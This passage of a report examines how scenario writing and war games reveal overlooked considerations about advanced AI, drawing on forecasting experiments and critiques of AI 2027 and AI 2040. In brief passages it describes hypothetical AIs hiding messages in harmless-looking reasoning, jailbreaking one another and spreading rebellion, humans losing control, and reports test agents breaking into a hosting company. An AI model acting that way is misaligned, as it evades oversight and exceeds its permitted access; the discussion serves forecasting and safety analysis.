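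Some participants worked alone, thinking about how each party to a conflict would see the situation, much as a writer does in an equilibrium check. Students working this way predicted the real decisions 33 per cent of the time, and naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, 31 per cent. Guessing would have scored 28 per cent. When groups of students played the parties and dealt with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time. In an earlier comparison by Green, using six conflicts, role-players scored 64 per cent and game theorists 37 per cent.

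These are large differences, but six or nine conflicts is a small sample, and the researchers chose them. None involved anything as unfamiliar as a country about to build superintelligence. The participants also chose from a list of options, so the experiments measured how well they predicted decisions, not whether they thought of new ones. The results mainly give a scenario writer reason to take a role-player's choice seriously when it contradicts the draft. They don't justify treating a whole game as a forecast. If players get each decision right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they will get three in a row right only about 22 per cent of the time.

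### Who is in the room

Players bring their own assumptions. In the early 1950s, two divisions at RAND tried to understand nuclear war by playing political and military games. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. A writer who had watched only one of these groups would have formed a misleading idea of what leaders do in a crisis.

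In *Intelligence Rising*, the people playing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often sat at the same table and planned their moves together, although the facilitator had presented them as separate teams. This may be how China would behave, or only how players from Europe and North America imagine it. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one after an election. Inviting someone who knows the government or company being played well helps, as does having a second group play the same period if the first group's choice changes the ending.

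American officials held several war games about Vietnam in the 1960s, and War on the Rocks reports that the findings were remarkably consistent even though the players and the design changed. The first game, in 1962, pointed to a long war in which the United States fought to avoid losing while its opponents were prepared to take years to win. When several groups reach the same result, it is less likely to depend on one group's habits, though they may all have learned the same doctrine.

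The players in a group can also all miss the same thing. The US Naval War College spent years gaming a war with Japan, and Admiral Chester Nimitz later said that nothing in the real war had surprised him except kamikaze tactics. The games were mostly a success, as the Hoover Institution presents them, but the American officers playing Japan apparently never thought of sending their pilots on suicide attacks.

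Players may reject a possibility that a writer would have kept. Many participants in *Intelligence Rising* resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future, although the facilitators saw a precedent in the East India Company. In a group discussion, the sceptics might have removed such a company from the story. Kastner, writing alone, could keep his ambitious chief executive in place and work out what everyone else would do.

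### When to play and when to write

A RAND memorandum describes the cost of crisis games as moderate compared with other research techniques. The *Intelligence Rising* games averaged about four and a half hours each. With ten players and a facilitator, that is about 50 person-hours, or more than a working week for one writer, not counting preparation of the materials. A simple decision game, in which people respond to a prompt and explain their choices, takes only one or two hours. Full-scale war games last for days and can take a year or more to plan.

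Games are most useful for periods when a few actors with opposing aims must respond to each other quickly. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) points out that Cold War crises suited games well because two opponents mattered far more than anyone else, decisions went straight to the top, and the organisers could play all the other countries themselves. The last months of an AI race might be similar. The users who grew bored with chatbots in *What 2026 looks like* are harder to represent, because there are hundreds of millions of them and no single player can decide when they will leave.

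Writing works better than role-play when a step depends on quantities or slow preparation. If a player announces that inspectors will verify the pause, a busy facilitator may let inspections start the same day. A writer with a timeline is more likely to notice that the inspection equipment takes one to two years to prepare. For the same reason, it makes sense to write a draft before the game. The draft gives the players a starting position with numbers, and the writer can compare their moves with those in the draft.

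The *Intelligence Rising* facilitators report that people tend to be more creative when they play in the same room than when they play online, because teammates argue with each other and don't drift off to read email. The facilitator can also follow what everybody is doing more easily in person.

A writer without a group could ask language models to play the actors. This costs little, and the writer can replay the same period many times. But copies of one model share the same training, so giving them different roles may produce less variety than inviting people with different backgrounds. The writer can check this by first listing every move they can think of, then counting how many of the models' suggestions are possible but not on the list.

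Even two people can play out a single bracketed question. For the question about idle chips in the specimen, one person could play the leading company and try to do as much research as the wording of the ban allows. The other would play an inspector who sees only the electricity bills and the documents the treaty requires. After an hour they could swap roles, and the new inspector would know where to look from having played the company.

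## What studies show about the gains and errors of imagining events in detail

Most of the discoveries described so far were reported by the people who write scenarios or run games. Psychologists have tested parts of the process in controlled experiments, though on subjects such as cars that won't start and plans for a flu lockdown. People overlooked important causes without noticing, and imagining an event as certain helped them think of more causes. Other experiments show that imagining an event in detail makes it seem more likely than it is.

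### Missing causes go unnoticed

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that fails to start. One group of students saw six branches plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each category caused.

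Students who noticed the gaps should have put the missing causes under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the average answers, given here as percentages.

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
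| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *"All other" if students had noticed every gap* | | *46.8* | *61.1* |

Students who saw the full tree blamed starting, ignition and mischief for 39 per cent of delays. Students whose tree lacked those branches put only about 6 points more under "all other problems", and assigned most of the rest to the battery and the fuel system. In a follow-up, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that starting failures of all kinds were less likely.

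Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did the same exercise. With three branches missing, they gave "all other problems" 21.5 per cent when it should have had 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people. That is a little harsh. The mechanics overlooked most of the missing share, but they moved about two-fifths of it into "all other problems", while students who saw the same pruned tree moved about a sixth. The groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members, so the difference may be due to chance.

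In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree. People may judge a cause to be rare because it doesn't come to mind, which psychologists call *availability*. Some causes may be ambiguous, so that someone who doesn't see an ignition branch counts loose wiring as a battery problem. Or people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The experiment pointed mainly to availability and, to a lesser extent, ambiguity. Trust in the tree didn't explain the underestimates.

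A list of ways that AI could go badly is also a kind of fault tree, and its author may be satisfied with a small "other" category for the same reason the students were. But this experiment doesn't show that stories work better than lists, because the students who did best had seen a longer list.

Some other cases that Slovic and colleagues collected are closer to scenario writing. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they also make people feel safe enough to build on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises. A calculation of water levels wouldn't show this, because it leaves out what people build. A writer who goes year by year and asks what residents do once the levee is finished has a fair chance of noticing the new construction.

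The same paper quotes research by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains tended to treat the floods they had recently experienced as an upper limit on future losses. Kates thought they were unable to conceive of floods that had never happened. No one has experienced an intelligence explosion, so people thinking about one can rely on memory even less.

### Imagining that something has already happened

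In a *premortem*, the members of a team planning a project assume that it has already failed and write down reasons why. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the technique, cited a single study to support it in a 2007 article. He wrote that the study, done in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, found that imagining an event as having already occurred "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

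*The premortem*, by Collins, reports that participants who imagined an event as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than those who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the popular 30 per cent figure is unsupported as a measure of accuracy. Someone who would otherwise have listed ten reasons might list thirteen, and the extra three could be trivial or wrong.

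The result is still encouraging for scenario writers, because they also treat uncertain events as having happened. For example, a writer who has reached 2028 takes it as given that a treaty was signed in 2027 and works out what each side does about it. But Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain one event, while a scenario writer mostly has to say what follows from it, which may be a different skill.

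Premortems also affect confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. The premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The experiment doesn't show whether either change brought their confidence closer to the truth, since nobody knew how well the plan would have worked.

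The best evidence on finding overlooked risks comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. Every team had 45 minutes to find risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Senior faculty members then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique had produced it. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both.

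The plan came from a real case in which the people responsible had missed some serious risks, so the judges could check which teams named those risks. Premortem teams also did so more often. The experiment gave teams equal time, used blind judges and had something close to a correct answer, so its evidence is far stronger than anyone can offer for the considerations raised in *AI 2027*. Its weakness is the small number of teams, which matters more than the number of people. The 101 participants formed between 17 and 25 teams of four to six, or only about ten teams for each technique.

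Some of the benefit may come from getting people to share what they already know. In one of Klein's examples, a team was designing software for planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then revealed that the software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Someone writing a scenario alone has no colleagues to hear from, so they should expect less from the technique than a team would.

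People don't always act on the problems they find. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams (68 people) that held premortems early in year-long projects. On average, a team named 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their designs. The team planning *AI 2040*, however, changed its real priorities after seeing how much depended on verification. EFCOG, an association of contractors that run American nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and judged them very good at drawing out risks, but the reviewers were practitioners assessing their own method.

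### Stories from the public

In *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger had 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators write scenarios about harm that generative AI might do to the news. In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), the same researchers asked 106 Americans for short stories about the good or bad effects of personal chatbots. They sorted the effects into themes and compared what different kinds of people expected.

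These studies are the closest to the claim that writing reveals missed considerations about AI, but they mostly show which effects come to mind for which people. They had no comparison group writing plain lists, so they can't show whether the story form brought those effects to mind. A theme also counts as a missed consideration only if it was absent from experts' existing lists of harms, and a map of what 106 people wrote can't establish that by itself.

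The stories also differ from scenarios as this report uses the term. A typical participant describes how a chatbot changes one person's life, much as the early workshop participants wrote about a character's day in 2035. Such a story can bring out loneliness or dependence on a chatbot, but it usually includes no rival companies or dates, so it is less likely to show how a rival reacts six months later.

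*Scenarios in Computing Research*, by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, reviews 59 papers published between January 2015 and January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the future of new technologies. Of these, 21 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those dated from 2022 or later. The review identifies five purposes for scenarios: to anticipate threats and risks, to learn what people need and value, to help marginalised groups imagine futures of their own, to provoke ethical reflection, and to explore reactions to a technology before its launch. Scenarios can serve most of these purposes without raising anything that experts hadn't thought of.

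Barnett and colleagues say that assessments by experts alone are prone to bias, which is a reason to expect the public to find effects that experts missed. People outside the field may lack some of the experts' habits as well as some of their knowledge. A straightforward test would be to give judges the same published list of AI harms and have them mark every effect in the stories that isn't on it. The judges would then do the same with lists of effects that a similar group wrote in the same amount of time.

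### How detail makes a story seem likely

Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. People often judge otherwise, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the *conjunction fallacy* in a 1983 paper. In their best-known example, participants read about Linda, who is outspoken and was concerned with social justice as a student. About 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

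In another of their experiments, more relevant to forecasting, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations, and their average was 0.47 per cent. The more specific story seemed over three times as likely, though it included only some of the ways relations might be suspended.

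The error can lie in either estimate. The group that read about Poland may have overestimated the chance of a suspension because the story was vivid. Or the other group may have underestimated it because nobody in it thought of an invasion of Poland, or of anything else that could plausibly cause a suspension. The detail would then have brought to mind a real route that the other group missed, as the extra branches did in the fault tree. The experiment can't show which error occurred, or whether both did. A writer who has just finished a scenario and now finds its ending more believable can't tell either.

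Critics of this research argue that people don't always read "probable" in its mathematical sense. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found the conjunction fallacy much less often when they asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. This weakens the claim that people can't reason well about conjunctions. It helps scenario writers less, because a scenario describes a single sequence of events, not a group of cases to count.

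A related error, the *simulation heuristic*, is judging an event more likely because it is easy to imagine. The AI Futures Project admits in a footnote that this error applies to its own method. Someone who has spent months working out one future in detail can picture it more easily than other futures, and may therefore overestimate its likelihood. Even explaining how a hypothetical outcome might happen tends to make people consider it more likely. Explaining a different outcome can reduce this effect, especially when that outcome is easy to imagine.

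This can spread from one writer to a whole debate. Slovic and colleagues point out that discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to remember and imagine, regardless of the evidence. In the 1970s, biologists working on recombinant DNA publicly raised the remote possibility that newly created organisms would escape. People praised them at first. Then speculation grew, the scarier scenarios got the most publicity, and many participants forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Leaders in the field soon regretted raising the subject.

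Writing several scenarios doesn't always stop people from overestimating how likely each one is. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports exercises in which experts considered possible futures for Canada and Japan in increasing detail. Exactly one of the futures for each country had to happen, so their probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but after the exercise they often added up to more. The experts had found something believable in each future and raised its probability without lowering the others enough.

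Suppose an analyst first gives Quebec a 30 per cent chance of leaving Canada and a 70 per cent chance of staying. They then imagine three ways of leaving, which they give 20, 15 and 15 per cent, and three ways of staying, which they give 35, 20 and 15 per cent. The total is now 120 per cent. Dividing each figure by 1.2 brings the total back to 100 but raises the chance of leaving to about 42 per cent, even though the analyst has only imagined ways it could happen or not happen and has learned nothing new about Quebec.

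Tetlock found that the experts most prone to inflating probabilities after imagining scenarios were the "foxes", who draw on many ideas and don't trust any single theory, though foxes were otherwise the better forecasters. So the people best at finding something to believe in each scenario may also have their probabilities distorted most. His exercises are closer to scenario planning, which uses a set of contrasting futures, than to *AI 2027*. Someone who writes just one future is more likely to inflate its probability at the expense of the others.

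### An unlikely path can reveal a likely problem

Even if people overrate the probability of what they imagine, writing a scenario can show them what they missed. A writer can badly misjudge how likely the scenario is and still learn something true about how important a missed consideration is.

Take a scenario of ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The probability of the whole path is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

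0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%

The estimated probability of a path is sensitive to small errors in the probabilities of its steps. If each of ten steps really has a 70 per cent chance, the path's probability is about 3 per cent. Such errors are common. When Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more frequent, people who put the odds that they were right at 100 to 1 were right only 73 per cent of the time.

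Suppose that while writing step six, the author realises that trailing companies will start to demand regulation. This consideration may matter in many futures other than the written one. If *p* is the probability of the written path and *q* is the chance that the consideration matters when events take some other path, its overall chance of mattering is:

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

With *p* at 11 per cent, everything depends on *q*.

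| Chance it matters off the written path (*q*) | Overall chance it matters |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 33% | 40% |
| 50% | 55% |

A consideration that matters on 40 per cent of all paths still matters on that many even if the path on which someone noticed it never happens. The conjunction fallacy affects the writer's estimate of how likely that path is, but it doesn't make the consideration false.

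The scenario gives almost no information about *q*. Its author has seen the consideration matter once, in a story they chose. They may well think it matters nearly everywhere because they imagined it vividly, which is another example of the simulation heuristic.

Scenario writers can count the steps that a consideration depends on. If the trailing companies' motive depends on only the first three steps, its conditions have about a 51 per cent chance of holding, whatever happens later. If it depends on the first seven, the chance drops to 21 per cent, though other paths might lead to the same situation. Considerations that arise early in a scenario, or depend on little of it, are therefore usually safer to rely on than those from the end.

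### Is the future a path at all?

Some forecasters object to writing out a path of future events at all. They think the range of possibilities gets harder to define the further ahead they look, and that a detailed story suggests unwarranted confidence in one model of events. In their view, scenarios become less meaningful, and eventually misleading, as the dates get later.

Forecasters who write scenarios mostly agree that many futures are possible. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo calls the future a branching tree and says he hopes other people will write more of its branches, so that readers can see several at once. Looking closely at a few particular futures is one way to learn what the full range contains. If a consideration matters in 40 per cent of possible futures, one future picked at random has a 40 per cent chance of including it, and five picked independently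 have a 92 per cent chance of including it at least once.

The chance will be lower than 92 per cent for real scenarios, because they aren't picked at random and one writer's five stories will share that writer's assumptions. The objection is also stronger for later periods. By 2040 there are so many possibilities that five stories are a tiny sample, and all five may have gone wrong in the same early year.

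Scenarios are also better at settling some disagreements than others. If someone expects AIs to gain power quickly without ever seizing it, asking them to write out the story may reveal a step that makes no sense. Scenarios help less when two people disagree about whether AI companies could sustain an intelligence explosion with the chips they already have, just by improving their software. Each can write a coherent scenario based on their own answer, so they need evidence about software research to settle the question.

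### A world that runs too smoothly

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, praises the AI 2027 scenario but calls it "unrealistically smooth". Choosing the most plausible next step every time leads to the planning fallacy, in which people expect a project to go roughly as planned and forget that something usually goes wrong. In reality, there might be huge tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan, or a chief executive who turns out to be a criminal. Some surprises speed things up, but the researcher thinks others can slow things down by more.

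In an invented example, ten steps have to happen one after another, and each has an 80 per cent chance of taking three months and a 20 per cent chance of taking nine. A writer who always picks the likelier duration will date the last step's completion at 30 months. This is the most probable single sequence, but its probability is only 11 per cent. On average, two steps are late and the total is 42 months, which is also the most likely total. So a writer can get every step's most likely duration right and still end up with a date that is probably too early.

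Adding a disaster to the story doesn't fix this. The MIRI researcher points out that including a couple of strange, important events would make a scenario more realistic in its strangeness, but less realistic because it predicts those particular events. The researcher therefore thinks humans lose control at the end of 2027 in the most likely story, while the median is around 2030 or 2031. The researcher expects people to look back on *AI 2027* as too fast. Its authors had said something similar about the gap between their most likely year and their medians.

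Besides getting dates wrong, a smooth story can miss considerations because it gives the actors few shocks to respond to. For example, if the White House never has to decide what to do about AI while dealing with a blockade of Taiwan, the story can't show what a distracted government would neglect.

Some of the finds rest on a premise from *AI 2027*, that one American company leads its rivals by at least three months. The researcher also rejects this premise, arguing that the leading companies will stay close together because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and because spies steal secrets. If so, trailing companies may never feel that they have lost, and Kokotajlo's point about their sudden interest in regulation would matter less often. That would make *q* smaller in the formula above.

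Yet the essay is itself rather good evidence for writing scenarios. Its author considered *AI 2027* wrong in many places, but going through it period by period still prompted a lot of specific thinking about what would happen instead. In one of the alternative futures the essay sketches, the AIs inside a company start trying to jailbreak each other (to get past each other's safeguards), and the rebellion spreads from one to the next. In another, employees and even some leaders of the companies that build AIs come to believe that AIs are people with rights. The author doesn't say which of these ideas were new.

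### False certainty

Dates and numbers can make a scenario look better supported than it is. A critic writing under the name titotal examined the models behind the timelines in *AI 2027* and argued that errors in them had created a dangerous illusion of certainty.

Part of the critique concerns a curve for the length of tasks that AI can complete. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05 and so on. As the doublings continue, their total time approaches 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months but never exceeds it. The curve therefore reaches infinity after 50 months, whether AI starts with tasks that take an hour or a second. Readers who see a precise date may not realise how much it depends on the choice of curve.

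Some of this criticism is about the models and would apply even if nobody had written a story. Some considerations also depend on the dates more than others. The idea that AIs might build lie detectors would still hold if the date were 2035 instead of 2027. Scott Alexander's update about open-weight models is less secure, because it depends on a fast intelligence explosion, which the same kind of model predicts.

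The AI Futures Project concedes that writing a concrete scenario may make a writer more confident while leaving them confused about parts the story skipped. It replies, reasonably, that outside reviewers can find the remaining confusion. Its other claim, that writing a scenario reduces confusion more than abstract argument does, is a guess. The experiments suggest that the effect on confidence depends on what people imagine. Students who imagined that the flu plan had failed became less sure of it. In scenario scrutiny, a policy's supporters imagine success instead, and people who explain an outcome tend to think it more likely afterwards. Supporters who manage to write the story may therefore become more confident in the policy than they should be.

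In her introduction to the interview, Sun summarises other critics, who say that *AI 2027* hides how much influence people have and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. That is a fair worry about a famous document, but it applies less to a private draft, whose writer can ask at each step what somebody could have done differently.

### Getting stuck on one story

The AI Futures Project thinks that perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario is anchoring on it, which means staying too close to it even after learning that it might be wrong. A policy that works well in the written scenario might do nothing in other futures. The project says this is partly why it writes many scenarios with different starting conditions and branches. Tetlock's research on experts suggests that writing many scenarios will help with finding problems but can still leave probability estimates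 unreliable.

Readers can also get caught up in details that don't matter, since a scenario's text doesn't show which ones the outcome depends on. The project used footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements in *AI 2027* to deal with this. These help readers who open them, but a busy official probably won't, and the project admits that such a reader also needs a short list of the main ideas.

A published scenario is like a fault tree with most of its branches removed. Its readers see one sequence of events, perhaps with a second ending, and have to imagine the many other possible futures for themselves. If they are like the students or the mechanics in the fault-tree experiments, they will greatly underestimate how much has been left out, and footnotes won't solve this problem. A scenario might therefore help its writer notice something new while making its readers less likely to notice anything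 else.

### Scenarios against lists

None of the experiments described here compares writing a scenario about advanced AI with spending the same time on a list or an argument to forecast it. The torpedo experiment has the closest design, but it compared two ways of finding risks in an engineering plan, neither of which involved writing a sequence of events. If five able people had spent as long on lists and arguments as the *AI 2027* team spent on its scenario, they would surely have found something too.

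To test this fairly, organisers would have forecasters record their beliefs, then randomly assign them to spend, say, three hours writing either a scenario or a list. Someone would then rewrite each new consideration as a plain sentence, so that judges could score its novelty and importance without knowing which method had produced it. If the methods differed by half a standard deviation, the organisers would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is several times as many as came to most of the workshops and games described earlier.

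Judging importance would be the difficult part. Gallop and Bischoff were able to check their teams' answers against a real case, but there is no real case of superintelligence, and judges who know the field may reject the considerations it has missed. Organisers could partly get around this by asking only about the next two years, sealing the answers, and having the judges score them again when the two years are over. That would test the method on topics like chatbots and chip exports, but a writer would still have to assume that the result also holds for an intelligence explosion.

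## How to test a find, and how earlier finds have fared

After finishing a scenario, a writer may have a dozen notes that look like finds. Some will turn out to be things the writer already believed. Others depend on one odd turn in the story or on a mechanism that a specialist would reject. Most tests for identifying these weak notes take hours or weeks. Comparing a find with events can take years, but several finds from 2021 to 2025 are now old enough for an initial comparison.

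### Was it new?

The first test is to compare each note with the page of beliefs written before the first draft. Someone else should preferably make the comparison, because the writer now knows the story and may misremember what the old notes meant.

A consideration can be new to the writer but familiar to other people. Kokotajlo told Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that dozens of people could probably have written *What 2026 looks like* just as accurately, but they were busy with their jobs at AI companies, nonprofits and universities. If he is right, other people had already thought of many of the considerations in that scenario. Writing them down still helps the writer, and readers who wouldn't otherwise hear of them. But a funder who wants to pay for research on a new idea should first ask a few specialists whether they have heard it.

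### Does it survive different premises?

The next test is to write a second scenario with different premises and see whether the consideration still matters. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are useful to compare because the intelligence explosion takes about a year in *AI 2027*, while governments hold it back for a decade in *AI 2040*. Lie detectors matter in both. They made a treaty possible in the war game for *AI 2027*, and for *AI 2040* the AI Futures Project lists them among the technologies it would like someone to develop sooner.

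Scott Alexander's point that open-weight models will be too far behind to matter holds up less well, because it depends on a fast intelligence explosion. The writer should therefore record that open models matter little *if the explosion is shorter than their lag*.

Both scenarios come from the same team, so a consideration that appears in both may reflect only the team's assumptions. The team wants a large set of competing scenarios. Its suggestions include an indefinite halt, domestic regulation before any treaty, limits on each country's stock of chips, and a single international project that stays well ahead of all others.

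Kokotajlo's point that trailing companies will start to call for rules matters most if domestic regulation comes first, because the companies would then be lobbying over the rules while still competing with each other. It matters less under an indefinite halt, where nobody pulls ahead, or under a single international project, where the companies are all far behind and have no race left to win.

### Does the ending need it?

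The writer can also remove the find from the scenario and rewrite everything that follows, as with any decisive step. This sometimes shows that the writer described the find wrongly.

*AI 2027* has its AIs switch from English to neuralese, but it also lists substitutes. Companies might train AIs to think in an artificial language that is more efficient than English and hard for people to follow. Or they might train the English reasoning to look nice, which would teach the AIs to pass each other messages that seem harmless. Either substitute would serve the story equally well, so removing neuralese doesn't change the ending if one of them replaces it.

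AI 2027 says its story would be importantly different, and more optimistic, if the AIs that automate research still reason in mostly faithful English. The difference depends on whether people can read the AIs' reasoning and trust what they read. If a government banned only neuralese, developers could still train AIs to reason in artificial languages that people struggle to interpret, or train their English reasoning to look harmless.

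### Do outside specialists accept the mechanism?

Specialists should get a paragraph describing the mechanism, without the rest of the scenario. Otherwise they may spend their time on the dates, or on whether superintelligence is possible.

The AI Futures Project says mainstream economists expect the economy to keep growing at about 3 per cent a year, while the project's author expects explosive growth driven by superhuman AIs. So an economist asked whether the economy of *AI 2040* is plausible will probably just say no. It would be more useful to ask, "If robots could build more robots and their number doubled every year, what would run short first?" An economist can answer that without believing the doubling will happen.

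The project's members admit they aren't economists and call their economic model "relatively scrappy". They also say they know much more about AI than about politics, and they ask for help from people who understand how the Chinese Communist Party would see a deal like the one in the scenario.

One conclusion Alexander drew from *AI 2027* still needs this test. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that if AI develops as fast as it does in the scenario, there will be no time for a grassroots campaign or safety laws, so safety will depend on a company's leaders, its alignment team and perhaps its other employees. This tempted him to encourage people who care about safety to join AI companies, when others were urging them to quit. But he warned that he had not checked this with experts, and that readers should do so before acting on it. Someone who studies labour disputes might ask how much influence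 those employees would keep once AI could replace them, the problem the strikers faced in the animal welfare game.

### Can someone investigate it?

A find is most useful once somebody can work on it. In its list of further work for *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project turns many of the scenario's weak points into questions.

For example, the plan slows AI partly by restricting research on algorithms. One question on the list is how much software progress would slow if nobody could run experiments that need huge amounts of computing power. According to the list, if progress would hardly slow, the plan needs another method, such as limiting computing power overall. This question is a good model for other writers because researchers can study it and readers can see how the answer would change the plan.

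Another item concerns weapons that advanced AI might make possible. The United States and China could agree not to build them, but either could gain an advantage by cheating. Without an agreement, an arms race could destroy the planet. The project suggests working out which weapons AIs of roughly human ability could develop, and whether they would favour attack or defence.

Other items aren't ready for this kind of research. *AI 2040* limits how persuasive AIs may be, but acknowledges that it has no concrete standard for distinguishing between helping someone learn and convincing them that you are right. Somebody has to define that difference before a regulator can write the rule.

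The AI Futures Project said it was considering sizeable prizes for progress on the list, and it has since done related work itself. According to a list of its posts, it published tentative proposals for American regulation on 5 August 2026. On 10 November it proposed verified disclosures of how companies divide their computing power, and on 18 November it proposed a way to slow AI by reallocating computing power.

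None of these questions has a date by which events will answer it. Where possible, the writer should also make a dated forecast. "Trailing companies will call for regulation" is too vague, because some company is always calling for some kind of regulation. This version is easier to judge:

> If one company's best model is at least six months ahead of every rival's, then within a year at least two of the next three companies will publicly support a legal limit on training.

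The writer then estimates how likely this is if the find is right and if it is wrong, say 60 and 20 per cent. If the companies do support a limit, the odds that the find is right triple (60 ÷ 20), so someone who started at even odds should now be 75 per cent confident. If the companies don't support one, the odds halve (40 ÷ 80), and that person's confidence should fall from 50 to 33 per cent. But if the writer thinks support is equally likely whether or not the find is right, neither result should change their confidence.

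### Hacking before bioweapons

Alexander expected AI-assisted hacking to alarm governments before AI-assisted bioterrorism did. In *AI 2027*, officials become alarmed in February 2027, when they see a model that hacks almost as well as the best humans. AI then moves from fifth to second on the American administration's list of priorities.

Real events moved faster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and limited access to the model's full hacking abilities.

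In early December, *AI #197*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, covered a joint statement by three American government bodies, including the National Security Agency, on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The government and eight large technology companies also urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz connected the news with what AI can do, but said the situation was not yet clear.

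Events have followed the order Alexander predicted. Hacking was the danger that produced serious incidents and urgent official warnings in 2026. He also thought that alarm about hacking might lead to rules that would already be in place when AI could help make biological weapons. By late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, the United States had a national policy for nucleic acid screening (checking orders for synthetic DNA). That fits his guess, though the policy may have had nothing to do with hacking.

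He also expected hacking to hurt the cause of people who want to pause AI, because Americans would not want to let China's automated hackers get ahead of theirs. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the hacking incidents as the reason Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a worldwide voluntary slowdown. President Trump opposed it. So the incidents strengthened the case for slowing down, at least among developers. Writers should therefore score a find separately from the consequences they draw from it.

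### Open models too far behind to matter

Alexander's claim about open models is untested, because it concerns what happens once the leading AIs pass the human level. Its premise, that open models are one to two years behind, is open to doubt. In *AI 2027*, an open model matches or exceeds Agent-0 in early 2026. Agent-0 was OpenBrain's best public model in late 2025, so open models are only a few months behind OpenBrain's public models. They are further behind the models it keeps private.

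The gap between public and internal models now matters in reality too. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and found three internal models better than any the public had seen. Anyone who compares open models only with released ones will therefore underestimate how far behind the open models are.

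Suppose the best open model is six months behind the best released model, which is three months behind the best internal one, for a total lag of nine months. If the leader needs twelve months to get from the human level to superintelligence, the open model reaches the human level three months before the leader reaches superintelligence. With a lag of eighteen months, it gets there six months after. The shorter lag would therefore weaken Alexander's argument, though the developers of open models might fall further behind once the leader's AIs were doing its research.

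The gap in ability can also grow even when the lag in months does not. If the leaders are progressing twice as fast as before, a nine-month lag equals eighteen months of progress at the old rate. In his comments on cryptography, Mowshowitz assumes that closed American models still have a large lead, and he thinks the consequences could be terrifying if they did not.

### Companies that call for rules

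In the July 2027 entry of *AI 2027*, rival American companies see that they are falling further behind and push for immediate regulations to slow OpenBrain. They are too late, because the president already supports OpenBrain.

In 2026, Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, a leading AI company, proposed a slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, according to The Indian Express. He later published a second essay with a five-part plan for AI legislation, and described steps that Anthropic had already taken on its own. OpenAI published a measure of how its base models had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and suggested using the measure to set the pace of development.

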